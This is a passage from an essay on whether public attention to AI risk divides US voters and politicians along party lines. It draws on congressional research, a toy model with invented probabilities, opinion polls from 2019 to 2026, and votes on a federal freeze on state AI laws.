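Low coverage may even be a result of bipartisan agreement rather than its cause. According to *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, an article in the student publication Brown Political Review, bills that everyone likes may be too dull to report. The parties probably would not have fought over water pipes, one of the article's examples, just because more people had read about them. Its other examples are the infrastructure package and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. The ban had drawn plenty of attention and support from both parties,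 though it had not passed.

Reporters do give more coverage to conflict. In *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*, a 2021 podcast episode from the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Mary Layton Atkinson described taking a standard list of important laws and finding that those passed by slim majorities had received five times as much coverage as those passed with overwhelming support from both parties. If conflict attracts coverage, prominent bills would look more partisan than obscure ones even if coverage changed no votes.

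But Atkinson also has evidence that coverage can reduce support for a bill. In two experiments, everyone read about the same Democratic plan to spend more on schools and the same Republican concerns. Some read that the parties were locked in a partisan brawl, others that lawmakers were trying to settle their differences. Those who read about a brawl were more likely to think the lawmaking process was broken. Many people, including supporters of the party that proposed a bill, turned against it for this reason even when they liked what was in it.

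John Lovett, another political scientist interviewed in the same episode, said that when an issue in Congress gets more coverage, reporters look beyond the party leaders for people to quote. Ordinary members then promote their own versions of the bill, and leaders find it harder to bring everyone back together. Lovett thinks members can stop a bill through the media much more easily than they can pass one. One of his examples is the 2017 attempt to repeal Obama's health care law, when Republicans agreed on repeal but not on what should come next. That dispute was within one party, so publicity can stop a bill without dividing Republicans from Democrats.

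There is decent evidence that loud public conflict makes a bill harder to pass, but little evidence that keeping a difficult bill obscure makes it easy to pass. Most of the bills that passed quietly also gave somebody money or did their opponents little harm. A law that forced AI companies to stop building their most advanced systems would not give anyone money, and it would do its opponents substantial harm.

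### When a president gets involved

Bazelon and Yglesias also relied on research by Frances Lee, a political scientist who studies Congress. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), Lee examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda than on other votes, even after accounting for the subject of each vote. Lee's explanation is that because the president is the most visible leader of a party, members of that party benefit when the president succeeds, while members of the other party gain little and may do worse at the next election.

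The effect is fairly large on subjects that have no obvious place on the left or right. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reports Lee's figures that 39% of such issues in the Senate ended in party-line votes, compared with 56% when the president had taken a position. A president makes little difference on subjects where the parties already disagree, such as the government's role in the economy. *Does Presidential Intervention Undermine Consensus for NASA?* (Dreier, 2016), which draws on Lee's book *Beyond Ideology*, reports that the biggest increase was on space, science and technology. AI risk fits best in that group.

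*Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support* (Baker, 2016) found a smaller effect with a different method. Baker compared members of the two parties who otherwise voted alike, using more than 6,000 votes in Congress between 1971 and 2010. Opposition members were about 6% less likely to support the president's position on a presidential priority. The gap widened when presidents devoted more of their State of the Union speech to an issue, but mainly when the other party controlled the House or the Senate. When one party held the presidency and both chambers, extra presidential attention had no detectable effect.

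Neither Lee nor Baker measured public attention, which can be low for a bill that a president champions and high for an issue that no president has mentioned. Their findings fit Ben's 2019 objection, that backing a presidential candidate would tie AI safety to a party, much better than they fit the wider fear of talking to the public. Presidents may also tend to pick issues on which a fight is already coming, in which case some of the division might have happened without them.

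Even a president's involvement does not always split Congress. In his State of the Union speech in early 2026, Trump called for a ban on large investors buying up family homes. The Senate put a version of the ban into a housing bill, which cleared a Senate vote by 90 to 8, and the House passed its own bill by 390 to 9. Wake Up To Politics' *Congress Keeps Working, With or Without Trump* describes the bill as a Secret Congress success. Few people knew about the bill, although 87% of Americans said affordable housing was hard to find. It became law in July without the signature of Trump, who was refusing to sign bills until Congress changed the election rules. ABC News' *Senators celebrate bipartisan housing bill becoming law despite Trump's refusal to sign* (2026) reported celebrations in both parties.

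Lee's more recent work also suggests that partisan division need not mean deadlock. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) looked at 312 priorities that majority parties in Congress had publicly announced between 1985 and 2024, either in their leaders' opening speeches or by giving a bill one of the low numbers reserved for important bills. Congress passed laws on 152 of them. The majority simply overrode the other party in only 14% of those cases. More often, it dropped the most controversial parts of its plan to win votes.

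About half of the priorities failed. The Niskanen Center's *Compromise Still Works in Congress and with Voters* reports that splits within the majority party caused these failures as often as opposition from the other party did, as Lee had found earlier.

A divided Congress may therefore still pass laws on AI risk, either by compromise or because one party has the votes. But laws passed by one party may not last. Democrats created clean energy tax credits in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans began dismantling many of them three years later. A safety law passed the same way might be repealed just as the systems it covered were becoming dangerous.

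### Prevention, useful delay and mere postponement

People who favoured keeping AI risk out of public debate rarely said what they expected to happen once that debate began.

- **Prevention.** By the time residents notice the plan, both parties on the council have agreed on a route. The agreement holds, and residents never divide along party lines. The hepatitis B vaccine went roughly this way.
- **Useful delay.** Residents do divide by party, three years later than they would have. But the town has used the time to buy the land and to finish a traffic survey that both sides trust.
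- **Mere postponement.** Residents divide three years late and just as sharply, and all the planners have to show for the time is a folder of minutes.

Keeping AI risk out of public debate may also have made no difference. If the public doesn't read policy papers on AI risk, the partisan fight would have started when AI began to visibly affect people's lives anyway.

Lasting results of work on AI risk could include a law, an agency with the power to inspect companies, or a generation of trained researchers. Such a result counts in favour of the low profile only if a public campaign would have prevented or weakened it. Many researchers would probably have entered the field anyway, and some might have entered sooner if they had heard about it on television.

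If Wei Dai was right that costly demands are what divide the parties, a low profile was never likely to prevent polarization, because somebody would eventually have to make those demands. Its value would then depend on what people got done in the meantime.

### An example with invented numbers

How likely does division have to be before another quiet year is worthwhile? Suppose that advocates want Congress to pass a useful measure with support from both parties, and that one of four chances applies in any year:

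- q = 0.05 is the chance of a measure while the issue is quiet.
- a = 0.20 is the chance after the issue gains attention, if the parties stay undivided.
- r = 0.02 is the chance after it gains attention, if the parties divide.
- d is the chance that attention makes the parties divide. To keep things simple, they divide at once or never.

All of these numbers are invented. With attention, the chance of a measure this year is d·r + (1 − d)·a, so a quiet year is better only if

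q > d·r + (1 − d)·a.

The right-hand side equals a − d·(a − r). Rearranging gives

d > (a − q)/(a − r) = 0.15/0.18 ≈ 0.83.

So staying quiet is the better choice only if the chance that attention divides the parties, d, is at least 83%. If d is 0.9, going public gives a chance of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038, compared with 0.05 for a quiet year. If d is 0.7, going public gives 0.074, so someone who thinks division quite likely could still have good reason to speak up.

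The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If attention without division would raise the chance only to 0.08, silence is the better choice once d is above 0.5. If a divided Congress is as likely to act as an inattentive one, so that r is also 0.05, silence is never better, however likely division is. The commenter who defended partisan campaigning in 2019 was in effect arguing for a higher r.

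The calculation so far assumes that silence only delays the gamble, but it could also improve the odds, for example if advocates spent the year winning respected supporters in both parties. Suppose one quiet year lowers d from 0.7 to 0.6. Advocates give up 0.074 − 0.05 = 0.024 in that year. Afterwards, going public gives a chance of 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.092 a year instead of 0.074, a gain of 0.018. Two such years more than make up for the quiet one. The yearly gain is the fall in d multiplied by (a − r). If silence instead raises d, because somebody careless brings up the subject first, the same formula gives the yearly loss.

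This is probably the strongest argument for a low profile, but it holds only if people use the time to prepare for the public debate rather than merely hoping it never comes.

Unlike the parties in the model, real parties take time to divide, and over climate change they took years. A slow division favours speaking up, because it gives advocates several years of attention before the parties have divided. The model also leaves out bad laws, which worried some people more than having no laws, and it treats every measure as equally valuable.

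That last simplification can change the answer. Over ten years at d = 0.7, going public yields 0.74 measures on average, compared with 0.5 for staying quiet. But the chance of getting at least one measure is about 40% either way, because most of the extra measures come in cases where the parties stay undivided and Congress acts repeatedly. If one good measure would be enough, the strategies are about equally good. People who expect to need many measures, each correcting the last, should be more willing to risk going public.

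### Objections to keeping quiet

If advocates stay silent, voters might first hear about AI risk from a politician they dislike or a company that dismisses the idea, and that impression could stick. Defenders of a low profile can reply that raising the subject first doesn't give anyone control over how it is presented. Atkinson thinks publicity can build agreement that a problem exists, because reporters often cover social problems factually, but that campaigners can't choose which solution gets attached to the problem or how reporters describe that solution. In a collection of New York Times articles spanning 30 years, Atkinson found that only 3% of the coverage of lawmaking was mainly about what the policies would do.

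This reply is fair, but it mostly supports keeping quiet about bills. An advocate could warn the public loudly about the danger and still negotiate the details of a law in private, much as the housing bill advanced with little fuss while the public complained about rents.

Silence also wins no supporters among voters. A politician who takes on a rich industry usually needs some voters to care, as Ikaxas saw early on, and the critic in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* later faulted the field for trying to save the world without the public's help. Silence also loses the field potential colleagues. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a rough consensus that blunt talk about AI would cause social havoc, but raises the possibility that many more people might help solve the problem if they knew about it.

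Secret Congress counters that the laws it describes passed without mass movements, and that a movement drawn mostly from one party can cause the division that advocates fear. Atkinson's later research suggests that this isn't inevitable. Attitudes to equality for women, Black Americans and gay people moved in one direction over 30 to 50 years, with some backlash, and Atkinson credits social movements that were more prominent in the debate than the parties. Fifty years is too long for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon, but slow persuasion is a reason to start early rather than wait.

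A few hundred people also probably could not decide how much attention AI got. They did not control journalists, film studios or the companies, and one popular product could undo years of discretion. They could reasonably answer that they only needed to avoid making things worse, but that makes the benefit smaller. In the invented example with d at 0.9, a quiet year adds 0.012 to the chance of a measure. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else starts the public debate at the beginning of the year, the quiet year adds only 0.006. The disadvantages of having no supporters and no practice at public argument do not shrink in the same way.

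The last objection is that if a technology might kill everyone, the public has a democratic claim to hear about it and to vote accordingly, even if people might vote unwisely.

Lee (2019), in *Congressional Transparency*, told a House committee that lawmakers need to talk frankly in private. In 1996, for example, a Democrat and a Republican negotiated new rules for pesticides in food, each trusting the other not to reveal his offers if the talks failed, and both chambers passed the result unanimously. But Lee also wanted the public to be able to find out easily what Congress had done and how each member had voted. Hers is a good argument for privacy while people settle the terms of a law, but it does not justify keeping voters unaware of the danger that the law is meant to address.

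Most people who kept a low profile on AI risk were not hiding anything. Bostrom's book was on sale, anyone could read LessWrong, and nobody has a duty to run a national campaign about everything that worries them. The democratic objection has little force against a researcher who just stuck to research. It has much more against the 2019 participant who did not want even the government to think about powerful AI yet, since elected officials could hardly prepare for something they had not considered.

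Lee also warned in her testimony that lobbyists have an advantage over ordinary citizens, who can't watch Congress as closely. The staff she interviewed valued secrecy partly because it kept lobbyists away from a bill. A low profile on AI risk didn't keep them away. The companies building AI already knew the arguments about catastrophe, and some had helped make them, so the people who hadn't heard them were mostly voters.

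## Whether voters have divided over AI since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and pollsters have regularly asked Americans about AI since then. If public attention makes voters divide along party lines, four years of polls should show it.

Polls show some partisan division over AI. By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were about 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast or to want stricter regulation. But most Republicans gave the same answers, and in 2023 they had been the more worried party.

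The parties look closer together or further apart depending on what voters are asked. A person can feel uneasy about AI without expecting it to kill anyone. Someone who does expect that may still distrust the government to regulate it, and someone who wants regulation may change their mind if China keeps developing AI anyway. Concern, belief in catastrophe, support for regulation and willingness to slow down therefore need to be considered separately.

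Sampling error also makes small differences between the parties hard to interpret. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults in August 2026 and gave a margin of error of 5.6 points for Republicans and 5.3 for Democrats. The margin for the gap between the two parties is √(5.6² + 5.3²) ≈ 7.7 points, so a gap of 6 or 7 points in a poll of that size may be due to chance. The same is true of a change in the gap from one such poll to the next if it is smaller than about 11 points.

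### Before ChatGPT

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, and published the results in 2019. Democrats supported developing AI slightly more than Republicans. With age, education, income and other traits held constant, the gap was 0.20 standard deviations, about as large as the gap between men and women (0.17) and smaller than the gap between people with and without programming experience (0.30). The party gap in support for developing machines that could do most jobs better than people fell to 0.11, which could have been chance.

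Zhang and Dafoe also asked how important it was to manage 13 problems that AI might cause. Party made no reliable difference to the answers, although the published estimate seems to apply only to bias in hiring, the problem with which they compared the other 12. People rated all 13 as important, but they rated a critical failure of AI systems, the problem closest to AI risk, lowest. On a separate list of 15 global dangers, people thought harm from AI was less likely than almost all the others, including food crises and terrorism.

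So the parties started out close together, and the small difference between them was that Democrats liked AI more.

### The parties change places

The most useful repeated question is Pew Research Center's, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

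Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less. The Democratic figure in 2023 was 46%, according to the Ohio news site Mahoning Matters. The figure for all adults that year was 52%, which implies about 58% for Republicans and a gap of roughly 12 points.

The parties' equal figures in 2025 may therefore mean that they had settled on a shared view, or that their views were still shifting and happened to match on the way to different positions.

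Polls from 2026 support both the view that voters have divided by party over AI and the view that they have not. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Two polls reported in September showed much larger gaps. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) described a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a gap of 22 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points.

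Most of the difference between July and September probably comes from the wording. When about 85% of people agree that AI is at least somewhat risky, the parties can't differ much. A question about "very serious" risks separates people who are alarmed from people who are merely uneasy, and more of the alarmed people are Democrats. But in September the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump publicly opposed one, so some of the gap may have been new.

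The change of president in January 2025 may explain part of the longer trend. People tend to think worse of how the country is handling almost any issue when the other party is in charge. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) presented a similar result from a February 2026 survey as a reversal. If the change of president moved opinion, a Democratic president could reverse it again. The parties never switched sides like this on climate change, even when the presidency changed parties.

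### Belief in catastrophe

Before 2023, people feared that voters would divide by party over AI risk itself, but the parties are fairly close on it. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In an early 2026 YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though some of them could have been thinking of nuclear weapons rather than AI.

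A 3-point Republican lead followed by a 9-point Democratic one matches the pattern in general concern, which was also higher among Republicans at first and among Democrats later. But it is weak evidence of a trend because the questions are so different.

Wording also affects how many people seem to believe in catastrophe. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But when The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Both figures can be right, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten might well call it a real possibility but wouldn't call it likely.

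### Safety, and who should enforce it

Most voters in both parties put safety first when asked to choose. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation. Fox News (2026) found a similar gap in May, when 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted AI policy to prioritize protecting the public.

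The gap is wider when a question mentions the government. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI, ScienceBlog reported. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

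The partisan gap is 6 or 7 points on safety as a goal, and 19 to 24 points on whether the government should do more to achieve it. Republicans are generally warier of regulation than Democrats, and probably brought that attitude to AI. They already had it in 2023, when they were the party more worried about AI. In August of that year, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared that AI regulation would go too far, according to the magazine Governing (2023).

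If this is right, much of the partisan gap on regulation is unrelated to campaigns about AI risk, and keeping AI risk out of public debate could not have prevented it. That part of the gap would have appeared whenever a pollster first asked about regulation.

Other evidence suggests that ideology matters less. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 in the United States, in December 2025. People's perceptions of AI's risks predicted whether they thought it needed regulation, but their self-described left-right position did not. However, Lundgren and Tallberg combined the seven countries in this analysis, and left and right don't mean the same thing in China, India and the United States. They also asked only whether AI "requires regulation", which is easier to accept than more regulation from a particular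 government.

An AI Policy Institute poll in June 2026 found negligible differences between the parties, and about ten times as many people favoured mandatory safety standards as favoured no regulation. In the LessWrong post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) called it the best poll available. But it asked people to choose between a sensible-sounding measure and no regulation, and politicians who oppose a bill seldom describe the choice that way.

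Still, Republican voters have not turned against regulation. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), a Politico article from May, reported that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters but didn't want the industry to develop it without government safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Politico that most Republican voters were "not buying" the idea that no regulation was best.

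### Slowing down while China does not

Support for caution depends heavily on what people think they would have to give up for it. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) reported in December 2025, about 80% of voters preferred careful development of AI to manage its risks, and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A majority of every group chose caution, though Republicans and conservatives were more likely than others to choose speed.

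In Politico's September 2026 poll, respondents were split on whether slowing AI development was acceptable if the United States might fall behind. Many people who saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity must therefore have been reluctant to risk the American lead to prevent it. According to Goddard, Trump's voters were especially keen to keep that lead.

Other polls had similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important. In May, about 60% of Democrats told Fox News that the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about 60% of Republicans said it should act independently. The gap between the parties is around 20 points, and their majorities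 are on opposite sides, which is not the case for domestic regulation.

This gap matters more for AI risk than its size suggests, because an agreement to stop building more powerful systems would almost certainly need China's consent, while a domestic law on testing or reporting would not. Supporters of different parties in Western Europe had likewise agreed more about the danger of climate change than about what to sacrifice to prevent it.

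Trump has made the same argument against slowing down, but Republicans did not necessarily learn it from him. They were already more hawkish on China than Democrats and less keen on international agreements, and they applied those views to AI.

### Which party voters trust

Another sign of partisan division is issue ownership, which means that the public trusts one party more than the other on an issue. If one party came to own AI safety as Democrats own the environment, the other party's politicians would gain less by supporting it.

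Two polls from September 2026 seem to conflict. Republicans led 42% to 40% on handling AI in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats, though Rasmussen has a reputation for results that lean Republican.

The Republican lead on AI in the Times/Siena poll was within the margin of error, so the result could also fit a small Democratic lead. It was still unusual, because Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, including the economy and immigration, each by 7 points. On AI, Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among people under 30. But young voters lean Democratic on most subjects, so this age gap may not be specific to AI.

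The poll results depend partly on which answers were offered. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, nearly everyone chose one, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. Navigator Research, a Democratic polling group, found 23% for the Democrats and 25% for the Republicans. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. On crime, 43% agreed with Republicans and 29% with Democrats, so at most 28% agreed with neither.

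Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. People who choose a party on the issue mostly choose their own, but only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Roughly three in ten of each said that neither was. One of those interviewed, a junior-high teacher in Utah, complained that politicians in Washington were "all just sitting there".

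### A worry that few people vote on

Whether voters divide by party over an issue depends on how much attention they pay to it. Many pay some attention to AI, but few pay much. In August 2026 Ipsos asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and 22% chose the economy. AI was not among the 14 problems that Ipsos listed in its results. "Other" got 7%, so at most 7% can have had AI in mind, unless some people counted it as part of the economy or another listed problem.

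The Argument's poll is more revealing because it also asked about extinction. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, most of them, a quarter of all voters, did not name it as a top issue. That leaves only about 2% of voters who did both. The other 4% who named AI presumably had other reasons.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74%), big companies (73%) or illegal immigrants (60%). A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks, and then mentioned the film *Terminator*.

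The agreement between Republicans and Democrats is less reassuring than it appears, because the fear was that they would divide once AI risk became salient, and by this measure it still isn't. People have heard of the danger, and many believe in it, but few politicians would lose an election over it. Polls show that four years of news coverage have not divided voters over AI risk as they are divided over climate change, but polls can't show what a presidential campaign about AI risk would do.

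In the comments on Herd's post, someone argued that AI would decide few votes even in the 2028 primaries. Herd agreed that AI wasn't very salient yet, but thought this could change quickly if people lost jobs or more AI agents misbehaved. Herd added that Americans' concerns are so scattered that AI could easily become as big a concern as immigration. That is plausible, since only 7% named immigration as the top problem in the Ipsos poll.

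### Whether voters copy their leaders

Unlike polls at a single moment, experiments can show whether party cues cause any of these gaps, because researchers decide who sees which message. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

Participants read either nothing or one of three invented political statements about automation and AI. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Everyone then answered questions about policy and could sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

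Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

But the optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign anything. People who were initially hopeful about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people who were initially gloomy responded more to a positive one, so the two groups' views moved closer together. Battiston and colleagues suggest this helps explain why politicians had avoided the subject, since it offered them little chance to mobilize supporters.

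This is mildly encouraging for people who worry about AI risk, because political argument about AI does not automatically drive people apart. The drop in willingness to sign also came from the statements that least resemble a warning. The drop was small, and it was in what people said they would do. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition.

The experiment is less informative about the fear of polarization than its subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, implies. The statements concerned jobs and the economy, not catastrophe. More importantly, they carried no party labels, and the differences that narrowed were between optimists and pessimists, not between parties. Party labels are essential to the case Ikaxas imagined, in which Trump's supporters reject a warning about AI because Andrew Yang issued it.

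A closer test would show three groups the same proposal, attributed to Trump for one, to a prominent Democrat for another, and to no one for the third. If Republicans supported the unattributed version but not the Democrat's, they would be reacting against the Democrat's endorsement, as Merkley and Stecula think they reacted to Democrats' messages on climate change. If only Trump's name changed their answers, they would be following him.

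Without that, the nearest thing to a test is Trump's own behaviour. By September 2026 he was promoting rapid development and attacking people who warned of disaster. The *Trump and AI* poll, released in the middle of that month, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, with another 42% unsure. When asked what Trump prioritized, 42% of Republicans said innovation and 28% said safety, but 73% put safety first themselves, so at least some of them must have known that they disagreed with him.

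Trump supports the AI industry, but the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, according to Gallup. Republicans are still the most trusting group.

Cues may take time to reach people, as Zaller's model would predict for a subject most voters don't follow closely. The cues also conflict. Steve Bannon, one of Trump's best-known allies on the right, has called for federal action on AI, so a loyal Republican can hear support for it or opposition to it from his own side.

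Democrats may be reacting to Trump more than Republicans are following him. In the same poll, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy and only 10% weren't sure. Their growing worry about AI since 2023 could be a reaction to a president who promotes it, or to what AI has done in that time. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reported that by November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved.

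### The gap on AI beside the gap on climate

The table compares party gaps on AI with the gaps on climate change given earlier.

| Question | Date | Dem. % | Rep. % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: more concerned than excited | June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI: at least somewhat risky for society | July 2026 | 85 | 84 | 1 |
| AI: safety before innovation | September 2026 | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| AI: want stricter regulation | October 2026 | 80 | 61 | 19 |
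| AI: developing too fast | September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| AI: government has done too little | February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| AI: risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AI: limit the building of data centres | October 2026 | 69 | 43 | 26 |
| Climate: effects have already begun | 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |
| Climate: government does too little | 2026 | 87 | 31 | 56 |
| Climate: human activity is the main cause | 2026 | 90 | 28 | 62 |

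The two questions about whether the government does too little give the fairest comparison because they are so alike. The partisan gap is 24 points for AI and 56 for climate. Most of the difference comes from Republicans, 53% of whom want the government to do more about AI, but only 31% about climate.

The largest gap on AI in the table is about data centres, which are not part of AI risk. They raise concerns about electricity, water and pollution, on which the parties already had positions. Even so, *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that the parties were 13 points apart on AI's environmental impact in a 2025 poll, the smallest gap for any industry in the survey.

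The comparison with climate today offers only limited reassurance, though, because Americans had been arguing about climate for almost thirty years by 2026. In 2001, about four years after the Kyoto campaign, Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart on whether they worried a great deal about warming. In September 2026, a little under four years after ChatGPT's release, they were 24 points apart on whether the risks of AI were very serious.

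By that standard, voters are dividing over AI about as fast as they first did over climate. The survey questions are worded too differently for a more precise comparison, and the early partisan gap on climate did not make the later one inevitable.

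## Whether politicians and donors have divided

Party leaders in Washington are more divided over AI than voters are. Most Republican leaders want to leave the industry largely alone, and most Democratic leaders want to regulate it. Voters may follow their leaders, as they seem to have done on climate change, so they could become more divided too. But politicians disagree much more about some AI issues than others, and catastrophic risk is not the most divisive.

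### From Biden's order to Trump's

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI. It required companies training the most powerful models to report to the government and share their safety test results. It also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs. Days later the administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department that would test advanced models.

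That December, Donald Trump, who was campaigning for president, promised to cancel the order. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and said the order imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

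This is roughly what one would predict from Frances Lee's research on presidents. A Democratic president took up a technical subject on which neither party had much of a record, and the leading Republican candidate publicly opposed him on it within about two months. The platform's complaint also resembles the worry on LessWrong in 2022 that diversity activism would absorb AI safety, since Biden's order covered both discrimination and dangerous models.

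Republicans seem to have objected more to the name and other parts of the order than to the testing. The renamed centre kept testing models. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, is a Republican.

Congress was slower to divide than the two presidents. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of this cooperation later "ground to a halt" and that Trump's hands-off approach had set Congress back. Magaziner has an obvious reason to blame Trump, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, also described Trump as the strongest voice on the subject, though as praise.

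Trump's cues have been inconsistent, though, so a loyal Republican who wanted to copy him would have had trouble knowing what to think. In June 2026 he signed an order that added some oversight of AI companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and, on the 29th, signed an accord with the heads of the leading companies on the safety of advanced models.

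### The freeze on state laws

The longest federal fight over AI was about whether states may regulate it. While Congress passed little, many states wrote AI laws, and much of the industry wanted a single set of national rules to override them. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on most state AI laws to a huge tax and spending bill.

| Date | Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
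|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | House vote on the Take It Down Act, against publishing intimate images without consent (409–2) | none against | 2 against |
| May 2025 | House vote on the tax and spending bill, including the freeze (215–214) | 0 for, 212 against | 215 for, 2 against, 1 present |
| July 2025 | Senate vote to remove the freeze from the bill (99–1) | 47 for, 0 against | 52 for, 1 against |

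The 47 Democrats in the last row include two independents who sit with them.

The House vote in May split the parties almost completely, but it is weak evidence that they are divided over AI. Almost every House Republican voted to strip states of their power over AI and data centres, as Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, has argued. The same bill also contained Trump's tax cuts and large changes to health care spending, and nearly all of those Republicans would have voted for it with or without a passage on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the freeze on state AI laws was in the bill and would have voted against it if she had.

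The Senate vote is better evidence because it was about the freeze alone. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had tried to negotiate a shorter freeze with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter in the Senate. She abandoned the compromise because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected, and proposed removing the freeze instead. The 99 votes for removal overstate the agreement, because Cruz himself voted for it once he was sure to lose.

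Republican leaders tried again that winter to pass the moratorium, this time through the annual defence bill. Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025) reported that they dropped it in December, although Cruz and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee responsible for much of technology policy, still supported it. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

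People who feared polarization before 2023 expected deadlock to stop safety laws. In 2025, disagreement in Congress stopped a proposal that would have weakened regulation, and the decisive disagreement was among Republicans.

### What members of Congress say

Three attempts to sort members of Congress by their views on AI give different pictures, partly because they asked about different things.

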